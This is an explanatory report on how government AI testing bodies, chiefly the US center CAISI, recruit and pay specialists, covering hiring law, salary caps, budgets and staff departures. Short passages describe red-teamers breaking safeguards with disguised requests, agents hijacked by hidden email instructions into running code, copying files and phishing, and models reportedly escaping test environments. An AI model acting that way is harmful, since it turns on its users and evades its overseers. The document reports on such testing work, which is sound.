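# Recruiting security researchers and AI engineers into government AI risk work on limited budgets

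## Who these government bodies need, and why they are hard to hire

Since 2023 several governments have set up small bodies to study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. These bodies need security researchers and machine learning engineers, but AI companies pay the same people far more.

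### The work and the people who can do it

Most of the technical work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. For a hacking evaluation, testers build a mock company network or choose a program with a known flaw, give the model a set of tools and record how far it gets. Biological evaluations need someone with laboratory experience to write the questions, because a model that can fix a failed experiment is more worrying than one that can only repeat textbook facts. Other staff attack the safeguards, looking for wordings, disguised requests or long conversations that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

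These bodies also have to write security standards. An AI agent (a model that browses the web, runs code and manages files with little supervision) can follow malicious instructions hidden in an email. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) cites CAISI research on such hijacking, in which attackers got agents to run unauthorised code, copy out sensitive files and send phishing messages to the victim's own contacts. Anyone writing guidance against these attacks has to know how they work in practice.

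Few people can do any of this work well. These bodies want offensive security researchers, who find and exploit flaws for a living, and machine learning engineers who can run a large model and get the best performance from it. They also want a handful of biologists and chemists who know which knowledge is dangerous. Generalists are a poor substitute because a badly run test tends to make a model look safer than it is. If a model fails only because its tools were broken, the tester may report that the model cannot hack.

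NIST did not have many such people to begin with. As a standards body, it publishes specifications and measurement methods so that two laboratories weighing the same sample get the same answer. Its traditional employee is a physicist, chemist or engineer who may spend years refining how to measure time, mass or the purity of a material. Those quantities are stable, but an AI model's measured ability depends on how skilfully the tester draws it out, and the developer may replace the model within months. NIST also employs cryptographers and computer security specialists, whose skills are more relevant, but writing an encryption standard does not prepare anyone to break a language model's safeguards, work that hardly existed before 2022.

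### An ordinary federal hire, step by step

Most US federal civilian jobs are in the competitive service, where the law requires open competition among applicants. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes the steps in hiring.

The agency first writes or confirms a job analysis, which lists the post's tasks and the skills they require. It then publishes an announcement on USAJOBS, the government's job site. Regulations require the announcement to include eighteen items, among them instructions for claiming veterans' preference. A technical AI policy job may appear as "IT Specialist", an example from rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, and few AI researchers search for that title. The Merit Hiring Plan, which the White House and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued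 in May 2025, added four essay questions to announcements for all but the lowest grades. One asks how the applicant would help advance the President's executive orders.

When the announcement closes, human resources staff check which applicants are eligible and qualified. For years they relied mainly on a questionnaire in which applicants rated their own skills, often from one to five. Applicants who understood the system gave themselves top marks. Agencies relied on self-assessment for 90% of public announcements in 2020, according to a government dashboard covered in Federal News Network's *Agencies struggle to find qualified talent through public job postings*, and the Niskanen Center's *Beyond the Checkbox* still gave that share in April 2025. The Chance to Compete Act of 2024 requires agencies to move to real tests of skill, and the Merit Hiring Plan barred them from ranking people by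 self-assessment without OPM's permission. OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Governmentwide Implementation Plan* sets the end of 2027 as the date for the transition.

Agencies then rank the applicants who pass screening. From 2010 they sorted applicants into quality categories such as "best qualified" and "well-qualified". A September 2025 rule introduced the "rule of many", under which the agency sets a passing score that sends enough candidates to the hiring manager. Under veterans' preference, qualified veterans move to the top of the list and the manager must consider them first, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting the Stage for a Positive Employee Experience*. If a post needs one rare skill and the screening questionnaire let unqualified people through, the veterans among them also move to the top.

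The hiring manager interviews and chooses from a short list called the "certificate of eligibles". A manager who finds nobody suitable has to ask for another list or post the job again. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed one manager whose hire took nine months because it required a second list. The case comes from research on environmental permitting staff, but the same rules apply to hiring an AI evaluator.

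The chosen candidate gets a tentative offer and usually has between a couple of days and a week to answer. Then the background check starts. The agency makes a final offer and agrees a starting date only after the check is finished. During these weeks the candidate has no firm offer from the agency and may well have one from another employer.

### How long it takes, and how often it works

The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal year 2024, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*, which uses that figure as its baseline and sets a target of 80 days. In August 2026, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, put the average at 87 days in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Some of that drop may reflect a different mix of jobs, because during a hiring freeze from January to October 2025 agencies could still fill certain posts, including those in national security and public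 safety, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Technical jobs take longer than average. Hiring for critical technical roles takes six to nine months, according to rebuilding.tech, compared with weeks at a technology company. One of its two authors runs an institute that places technologists in government, so he knows the process well but also has an interest in reforming it.

Only 51% of jobs posted on USAJOBS lead to a hire, according to rebuilding.tech, and the 2020 dashboard showed a selection from 53% of the announcements that used self-assessment. The Jackpot's *How Many People Can the Federal Government Lose Before It Crashes?* reproduces a much lower count, in which more than 73,000 jobs were posted between the January 2025 inauguration and mid-November of that year and a candidate was selected for about 14,400, or one in five. Many of those postings were still open or in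 process then, and the hiring freeze covered most of the period, so about half is the safer estimate for normal conditions.

In 2020, agencies made a selection from every job announcement that used subject matter expert assessment, a pilot scheme in which people who do the job screen and interview the applicants. This is only limited evidence that better screening helps, because few announcements used the scheme and an agency that lends its own experts to a recruitment probably wants the hire badly. Announcements that used OPM's online tests led to an offer 57% of the time, and those that used miscellaneous alternatives did so 37% of the time.

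The effect on speed is just as unclear. According to rebuilding.tech, reformed hiring at the Interior Department cut the average time to selection from 45 days to 16. *Describing Candidate Assessments and Hiring Outcomes* (2023), a broader study of the same department by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, found no improvement that large. When candidates assessed themselves, the short list took 12 days from the closing date and selection took another 37. When staff assessed candidates by hand, these steps took 27 and 34 days, 12 days longer in total. Under both methods, most of the delay came after human resources had delivered the list.

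### Exceptions that skip steps

Congress has allowed OPM to grant direct-hire authority where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. An agency with this authority can skip ranking and veterans' preference, and a manager can choose candidates by reading résumés. OPM granted it for AI work under the Biden administration's executive order on AI. It covers IT specialists, computer scientists and engineers working on AI, among other jobs, and runs through 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner (Government Executive, 2024). Mahmood found agencies using it in public listings for posts such as "AI Standards Architect".

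The excepted service covers federal jobs outside the competitive hiring rules. Two of its divisions, Schedule A and Schedule B, let an agency approach a particular person and appoint them without the usual competition. Some excepted posts also have their own pay rules. The Pentagon can hire a limited number of "Highly Qualified Experts" and pay them above the normal range. Mahmood proposes a civilian equivalent for AI, with up to 20 experts per agency.

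A term appointment fills a post for a fixed period, usually more than one year and up to four. It suits work whose funding may not last. It does not by itself exempt the agency from competitive hiring, but the agency can combine it with direct hire. Agencies can also borrow people from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970.

People brought in through direct hire still go through the background check and are still paid on the ordinary scale, and both are large problems. Mahmood thinks the authority makes candidates easier to select, but that attracting them remains the harder part.

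### The pay gap

The General Schedule (GS), the standard federal pay scale, has fifteen grades of ten steps each, plus a locality payment for expensive areas. A senior evaluator could expect to be at or near GS-15, the highest grade. In the Dallas area, grade 15 starts at $160,836 and rises to $193,005 at the seventh step, according to NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. The last three steps all pay $197,200 because the law caps GS salaries at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for top political appointees. Washington has a higher locality payment, 33.94% according to OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, so its staff start at a higher salary and reach the cap at an earlier step. OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* lists a general raise of 1% for 2026.

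Bonuses help a little. An agency can add up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. For someone at the salary ceiling, a 25% bonus brings the year's pay to $246,500. Total pay, including bonuses, normally can't exceed Level I of the Executive Schedule, which is $253,100 in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. That is less than the $295,800 a 50% bonus would otherwise produce. OPM can lift the limit through "critical position pay", but each post would need a separate case. Senior executives have their own pay band, with a maximum of $228,000 in the White House (2025) pay schedules.

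| Annual pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grade 15, first step, Dallas area (2026) | $160,836 |
| Ceiling on GS salary (2026) | $197,200 |
| Highest senior executive salary (2026) | $228,000 |
| Normal ceiling on total pay, with bonuses (2026) | $253,100 |
| Median software engineer at AI companies, as Mahmood reports | over $500,000 |

So the median engineer at these companies makes about two and a half times the top GS salary. Mahmood wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and took the figure for engineers' pay from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report what they earn. Its totals normally include stock and bonuses, so the gap in salary alone is smaller than the table suggests.

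The rest of the gap is equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to acquire them, which can multiply in value if the company grows. A government has no shares to give, and an engineer who resigns from a company before their shares have vested usually loses them. Mahmood also mentions a reported $1.5 billion package at Meta, and the chip company Nvidia, where over 80% of staff have become millionaires. The Meta package doesn't show what a typical evaluator gives up, but the Nvidia figure is more relevant because it concerns ordinary staff in a boom.

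### Obstacles other than pay

Money aside, a specialist who wants the job can run into any of these:

- Federal applicants must in most cases be US citizens, which rules out a large part of an international field, and British security clearances usually require several years of residence in the UK.
- Clearances run from a simple background check to a Top Secret investigation with interviews of friends, relatives and neighbours, and the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) asks Congress to reduce the long waits.
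- Conflict-of-interest rules keep officials away from matters that affect companies whose shares they own, so an engineer from an AI company normally has to sell, since testing that company's models is the job.
- Agencies complain of too little secure computing power for AI, while researchers at the leading companies have some of the world's largest clusters of chips.
- New federal employees serve one or two years of probation with limited job protections, as GAO describes, and thousands of probationary staff were among the 386,826 people who left the government between January 2025 and January 2026, by the count in Fortune (2026).

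Most of those 386,826 people resigned or retired, and only about 17,000 left through reductions in force. The position of new recruits matters more than the total to someone weighing an offer, because anyone who joins from industry starts on probation.

### Is pay the main barrier?

People who study federal hiring disagree about which of these problems matters most. Mahmood emphasizes pay and thinks direct-hire authority has already solved some of the procedural problems. If that is right, a body that stays on the ordinary pay scale will keep losing its first choices however fast it hires. rebuilding.tech argues instead that plenty of capable people in industry would accept government work, but the hiring process fails to select them. It recommends expert screening and shared candidate lists, and notes that the pilots improved hiring without higher salaries. However, the pilots covered government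 jobs in general. They show that agencies can choose better from the people who apply, but they don't show whether security researchers at AI companies would apply.

The Partnership for Public Service blames agencies' hiring difficulties on a 1940s pay and job classification system built for clerical work, and on human resources offices that typically lack the capacity to recruit technical staff.

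The appeal of mission is harder to measure. The Partnership for Public Service's *Survey Finds Trump Administration Failing to Effectively Manage Government* reports that 95.4% of federal employees surveyed said it was important to them that their work contributes to the public good. But these employees had already chosen government, and the figure doesn't measure how much salary an outsider would forgo. AI companies also recruit on mission, and Mahmood observes that many top researchers pick an employer for its ideology and sense of purpose. A government body may have an advantage in offering access to classified threat information and a role in judging every developer's models instead of one company's.

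The cases differ enough to test some of this. AISI pays above the normal civil service scale and also hires faster, so the effects of pay and speed are hard to separate. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, got a special pay system for security experts and later went through deep staff cuts. If little besides pay mattered, its specialists should have been comparatively easy to hire and keep.

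## The US testing center: how many people its budget can pay for

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023, under President Biden. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and directed it more towards national security risks and foreign models. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name at the top of NIST's web page. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Most of the budget documents predate this change and use the name CAISI.

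### What the center has to do

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with over 90 recommended actions. In a briefing for its advisers, NIST (2026) counted more than 25 that name the agency directly. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, published by Granted AI, a website for grant applicants, puts CAISI's share at 17.

Much of this work is testing. CAISI examines American and foreign models for skills that would help someone hack a network or make a biological or chemical weapon. It also looks for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system) in Chinese models, and under the plan it is also meant to check whether those models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. The other work includes guidelines to help other agencies run their own tests, new security standards for AI data centers, and meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations.

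The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, sorted these tasks into four groups in 2026 and estimated the cost of each. It notes that the plan recommends actions but doesn't require them. The plan also provides no money, since only Congress can do that.

### The money so far

In July 2024 the institute won $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for improving agencies' technology, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). GSA is the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and property. IFP describes the award as a loan spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. (A US fiscal year starts on October 1 and takes the name of the year in which it ends.)

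For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. The $10 million is a ceiling, so NIST could give the center less. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes this wording from the statement accompanying the law, and *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives the same split. Granted AI wrongly credits CAISI with the whole $55 million.

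The Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's yearly budget at $10 million, and IFP puts it at about $15 million. The lower figure counts only the appropriation, while IFP adds half of the loan, or $5 million a year. The loan probably arrived less evenly than that, because NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2025, which is likely to be part of it. The two years covered by the loan ended on September 30, 2026, so $10 million is now the better figure unless the center has some of the loan left over.

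The administration's fiscal 2027 request for NIST includes $27 million for CAISI, an increase of $16 million over an existing base of $11 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of new models and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The base is $1 million above the 2026 appropriation, for reasons not given in the request. The request would also cut NIST as a whole from $1,847 million to $854 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), and AI is the only program that would get an increase.

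Congress had not settled NIST's fiscal 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 32 to 28 on May 13 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). That bill gives NIST around $1 billion (Hill Heat, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. It gives NIST $1.1 billion, and the committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives no figure for CAISI. Neither bill adopts the administration's proposal to halve NIST's budget, which leaves more room for CAISI but doesn't guarantee it any money.

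A separate bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 through 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization permits spending up to a set amount, but Congress must still appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He admitted that nobody could yet know how much the center needs.

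### From a budget to a number of people

IFP's cost model starts with a salary of $195,200, which was the top of the General Schedule in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, facilities and administration. The multiplier comes from NIST's own accounts, in which running the agency's research in-house cost 1.78 times what it spent on salaries. IFP then adds 10% for other overhead, and on top of that total another 10% for outside contracts and grants and 8% for computing:

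- $195,200 × 1.8 = about $350,000, the all-in cost of one employee
- $350,000 × 1.10 = $385,000 with the extra overhead
- $385,000 × 1.18 = about $454,000 with contracts and computing

The rough headcounts below come from dividing each budget by $454,000 and are not IFP's own figures. The last two columns assume that the center doubles some or all of its salaries and that every other cost rises in proportion.

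| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff | Staff if a quarter earn double | Staff if all earn double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | 22 | 18 | 11 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 33 | 26 | 17 |
| $20 million | House Science Committee bill | 44 | 35 | 22 |
| $27 million | Fiscal 2027 request | 59 | 48 | 30 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the tasks | 185 | 148 | 92 |

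So the 2026 appropriation pays for 22 people to do 17 tasks, and a few of them would be managers and support staff. IFP also priced a "limited" center at $26 million a year, close to the $27 million request. That center would run basic tests on new American and foreign models but would have little time to work with industry, foreign partners or the intelligence agencies.

### Checking the estimate against NIST's own figures

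NIST's budget documents count the staff on all its AI work together, so there is no official headcount for CAISI to compare with the 22. The fiscal 2027 request still provides a good test, because it lists the 34 posts that an extra $16 million would create, at an average of $472,000 each. IFP's model is within 4% of that figure.

The match is partly luck, because NIST plans to pay these 34 people an average of about $145,500, far less than IFP assumes, and to spend more on other things. In the first year, salaries and benefits take $5.1 million of the $16 million. The largest remaining items are research contracts, other outside services, communications and equipment. A center that paid the salaries IFP assumes and also covered these other expenses could afford fewer people than the table shows.

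NIST's wider AI program has 93 posts and $56 million in fiscal 2026, or $602,000 a post. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 17 people instead of 22. The wider program may spend a larger share of its budget on grants and outside research than CAISI does, so 17 is probably a low estimate.

The figure of 185 at the other end of the table looks slightly high. IFP's four groups of tasks come to $52 million, which would pay for about 149 people at $350,000 each if all of it went to staff. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten specialists, which brings the total to between 164 and 173. IFP also warns that using one salary for everybody overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers.

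The 34 posts include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two "Members of Technical Staff", a title borrowed from the AI companies. Only two are senior cyber offense specialists, one of whom would earn $143,913 and the other $169,279. The higher salary is about a third of the median that Mahmood reports for software engineers at AI companies.

### What higher pay would cost

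Doubling everyone's salary would halve the staff only if all other costs doubled too. The table's last two columns are a worst case because rent and computing costs don't rise with salaries. If only salaries rose, a $10 million center that paid a quarter of its people double would have about 20 staff instead of 18.

The law limits salaries more tightly than the budget does. Twice $195,200 is $390,400, but the normal ceiling on a federal employee's total pay is $253,100. IFP suggests using special posts for senior scientists and specialists, or the excepted service, to pay senior researchers more than the General Schedule allows. If the center used these to raise a quarter of its staff to the $253,100 ceiling, it would have to give up only one or two of its 22 posts, even if every other cost rose in proportion. Its small budget is therefore a weak reason to pay its best people less than the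 legal maximum, though a much better reason for having so few of them.

### Why the center can't safely promise permanent jobs

NIST has to pay a permanent employee every year, but Congress decides its funding one year at a time. NIST can carry some unspent funds forward, as it did with $81 million of research money from fiscal 2025 into 2026, but these can't support a salary for long.

The decision also tends to come late. The president signed the fiscal 2026 bill on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. According to NIST's budget briefings, NIST then has to write a spending plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it before the funds reach the agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) showed the 2026 plan under executive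 branch review on June 16, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left.

Rebuilding.tech estimates that critical technical hires take six to nine months. A manager who waits until funding is certain before advertising a post may not fill it until the next fiscal year. NIST allows for some of this delay by budgeting for only 25 full-time workers in the first year of the 34 new posts, which is equivalent to each post being empty for about three months. That allowance looks optimistic if the bill passes in January again.

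If Congress hasn't passed a spending bill by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running, often at the previous year's funding level. NIST operated under one for all of fiscal 2025. A continuing resolution makes it harder for an organization to grow, because a requested increase isn't available until the full bill passes. It also lacks detailed instructions on how to divide the money. CAISI's $10 million comes from such an instruction, so without one, its share depends more on NIST's management.

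The loan made up a third of IFP's $15 million, enough for 11 of the 33 people in the table, but it had an end date. The center could reasonably spend it on contractors, computing or people on fixed terms. If it used the money to hire people permanently, it would have to move them to its ordinary budget two years later, and that budget has no obvious room for 11 more people.

No act of Congress establishes CAISI. The commerce secretary can rename it and change its mission, and can presumably also close it. Its chain of command can change just as easily. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

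The House Science Committee's (2026) bill would put the center into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and provide for a study of how much money and authority it should have. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan draft, includes a similar section in a much larger package. It would also override many state AI laws, so it may meet more resistance. Either measure would make the center harder to abolish but would not oblige Congress to fund it.

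This matters most to the engineers the center most wants to hire, who would give up company shares to join. A term appointment is the honest offer when funding is uncertain, but the job has an end date, and the center might close before then.

### Other places to find money

The largest and quickest option is for NIST to move money from its other research. IFP puts the account that funds NIST's laboratories at about $1.1 billion and estimates that 70% of it is flexible. On those figures, moving 1% of the flexible part would provide $7.7 million, enough for about 17 people.

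More money for AI work has to come from other programs. The fiscal 2027 request would add $16 million to NIST's AI program while cutting quantum research by $29.5 million, biotechnology by $20.4 million and basic measurement work by $52.9 million. It would also cut $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy research, which employs some of the people at NIST whose skills are closest to CAISI's. A director who took still more from these programs would antagonize colleagues whose help the center needs.

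The Commerce Department also has a Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, which pays for one-time costs. The fund can't responsibly support permanent staff, but it could pay for computing equipment or short-term outside work, freeing some of the center's regular budget for salaries.

The Economy Act lets one federal agency buy services from another, so CAISI could charge other agencies for evaluations. Other agencies want its help. Under an agreement announced in March 2026, for example, CAISI gives GSA tools and advice for testing the AI models that the government buys. But such work would shift the center's few specialists towards its customers' priorities. An agency choosing a model for office work wants to know whether it can do paperwork reliably, and may have little interest in whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

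IFP lists borrowed staff among the stopgaps and thinks all of them together wouldn't support even the limited center. It also backs a proposed NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could take private money for fellowships and partnerships but would not replace appropriations for the core work.

### The case for a bigger center

IFP mainly argues that advances in AI keep surprising the government. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in hacking ability in spring 2026, the White House hurriedly formed a task force and financial regulators called bank chiefs to an unplanned meeting. CISA, which helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. IFP thinks a larger center would track these abilities as they develop and warn other agencies sooner. The administration prepared its $27 million request before either model came out,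 so it doesn't account for them.

Comparison with the UK strengthens this case. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of what the UK spends on AISI, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. IFP's $84 million would roughly close that gap. IFP also calculates that the US would need to spend $850 million a year to match the UK as a share of total government spending, but this comparison is misleading because testing a model for hacking skills costs about the same whether the government doing it is large or small.

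Increasing the center's budget has bipartisan support. In an October 2026 letter, Senators Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to give the center "both the budget and the technical expertise" to keep up with frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). They cited tens of thousands of incidents under examination in which models escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards or behaved unexpectedly in other ways. Among conservative publications, City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argued that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity, and the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Releases New Issue Brief on Strengthening AI Readiness Across Federal Government* makes strengthening it a main recommendation.

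OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company has a stake in who tests its models, but a developer asking for a stronger examiner is still notable. The voluntary system depends on the companies' cooperation, and they get more out of it if the testers are skilled.

### The case for staying small, or fixing something else first

Few people have argued openly that CAISI should have less money, but some lawmakers' decisions would limit its size. The House Science Committee's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew that one as well because he couldn't say what the right number was. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he wanted more than $20 million but didn't want a fight over the figure to endanger the bill.

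CAISI can also reasonably leave some of the work to others. IFP assigns few staff to general tests of ability because AI companies already run them well, and it expects much of the research on backdoors to happen outside government. CAISI leads a group of agencies that includes the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, whose experts can help with nuclear, biological or classified questions. A center that mainly coordinates such experts needs fewer of its own, but its staff still need enough skill to recognize when someone else's test is bad.

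IFP also suggests that the center could build its tests first and then move the builders to other work, since a finished test can run for many years. This is the least convincing part of its proposal. Once every new model passes a hacking test, the test no longer shows which model is more dangerous. Someone then has to write a harder one, so the center would probably save few staff this way.

Others doubt that a bigger budget would give the center much influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, describes a center short of authority as well as money. CAISI played only a peripheral part in the administration's decisions to put export controls on two Anthropic models and to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* credits CAISI with a working evaluation program that has published several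 assessments, including some of leading Chinese models, but found no public sign yet of how other agencies use the results. NIST's target is for the extra $16 million to raise the number of reports published in fiscal 2027 from four to eight. That count omits findings the center shares privately with companies and security agencies, but it is the only measure of results that NIST attached to the request.

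Even with a larger budget, the center might be unable to hire the people it wants, because the pay caps, slow hiring and share-sale rules that Mahmood blames for making government uncompetitive would remain. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes avoiding these obstacles with a federally funded research center, an outside body that works for the government but can compete with industry for staff. NIST ended its March 2026 briefing by asking its advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

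NIST's accounts give this objection some support. In fiscal 2025 its AI program had $51 million in new money and committed only $38 million, or 75%. Quantum research and biotechnology committed about 97% of theirs, so the problem was not agency-wide. The AI program also had 81 posts but only the equivalent of 67 full-time workers, or 83%. The rest of NIST's research had filled the same share of its posts, which suggests that the gap came more from that year's hiring freeze and departures than from a shortage specific to AI staff. These figures cover the whole AI program and don't show how much of the uncommitted money was CAISI's.

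Whether money or recruiting limits the center's size seems to depend on the budget. At $10 million, money is a limit, because even perfect recruiting would leave the center with about 22 people. The $27 million request would add 34 posts, which a determined agency could plausibly fill in a year or two, though not at its planned salaries if it wants experienced people from AI companies. Going straight to $84 million would mean finding about 160 more people under the same pay ceiling and hiring rules, so much of that money would probably go unspent or to contractors in the first years.

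## The US testing center: directors and staff who left

CAISI's budget pays for about two dozen people, so a handful of departures can undo a year's hiring. Departures also make later hiring harder, because specialists considering an offer can easily find out what happened to people who accepted one before.

### The first hires, 2024

Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised President Biden on economic policy, became the institute's first director in February 2024. Two months later Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety. Christiano had more experience than almost anyone in testing AI models, the institute's main task. He had led a research team at OpenAI, where he helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose staff ran some of the first tests of whether a model could copy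 itself or acquire resources without human help.

VentureBeat reported in March 2024, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. They objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, part of which treats human extinction from AI as one of the world's most pressing problems. They feared the appointment would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. It went ahead.

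The dispute was about neutrality, not pay or slow hiring. NIST depends on a reputation for being neutral about what it measures, but many of the people who had spent years studying dangerous AI did so because it worried them. Ruling them all out would have left the institute with very few candidates. Christiano's appointment showed researchers who were considering following him that the government could hire someone of his rank on a federal salary, though the leaks suggested that they might not be warmly received.

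### The dismissals of early 2025

Kelly announced her departure in early February 2025, less than three weeks after President Trump took office. On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees at the time (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*), so the plan covered about one in seven.

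The plan targeted employees still on probation. An agency can usually dismiss them with a short written notice, and they have few grounds for appeal. After probation, the agency normally has to give advance notice and reasons, and the employee can appeal to an independent board. An administration that wants to cut staff quickly therefore starts with the newest employees, whatever their jobs are.

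The institute was little more than a year old, and most of its employees were still on probation, whereas probationary employees are a small share of the staff at an older laboratory. An engineer whom the institute had spent months recruiting for a rare skill had less protection from dismissal than an administrator with ten years' service. Axios (2025) could not establish whether the administration was targeting the institute's work or only the employees who were easiest to fire.

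The cut turned out much smaller, with NIST dismissing 73 people on March 3. Some employees had received verbal warnings on February 19, before officials had decided how many to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025). Axios (2025) reported that 42 of the 73 worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same numbers but says the 42 were hired under a CHIPS Act power meant for "scientific, engineering, and professional personnel", so some of them may have been technical staff.

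Neither outlet gave a figure for the institute. If Axios was right, the institute lost no evaluators that day. An Associated Press story on ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center "has experienced departures", but gave no number. NIST also lost people from its Computer Security Division, which works on cryptography and cloud security and whose staff have skills among the closest to CAISI's. A former official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive called those departures "massive".

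The legal basis for the dismissals was also weak. A federal court in California had recently ruled that OPM, the government's personnel agency, had no authority to order other agencies to fire people, and the National Science Foundation had begun rehiring its own probationary staff. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) told NIST in a March 11 letter that the government had reversed some of the firings, partly because of court rulings. Still, a job that a court may restore after some weeks is not very attractive to someone with other choices. Axios doubted that dismissed science and technology staff would want to return, given private-sector demand for them.

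Two days after the plan leaked, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025) that AI experts who had considered joining the government might have second thoughts because the jobs no longer looked secure. He was writing about 497 dismissals, not 73, and he counted them all as AI experts, though most were not. But his point about security doesn't depend on the number. The institute's staff spent twelve days expecting to lose their jobs, and those with the best offers elsewhere had the most reason to leave.

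### Burns, Fall and Raman, 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to direct CAISI. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so his appointment would have given the center a leader who knew from the inside how two of the main AI developers build and test their systems. He was gone within four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

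There are two accounts of why Burns left. The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The department had chosen Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join.

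Anthropic was a sensitive name that spring because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". That makes the Post's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. The two accounts could also both be true, since the department could have chosen Fall because the White House objected to Burns. The department has given no other reason. The government certainly selected Burns, changed its mind almost at once and publicly named a replacement.

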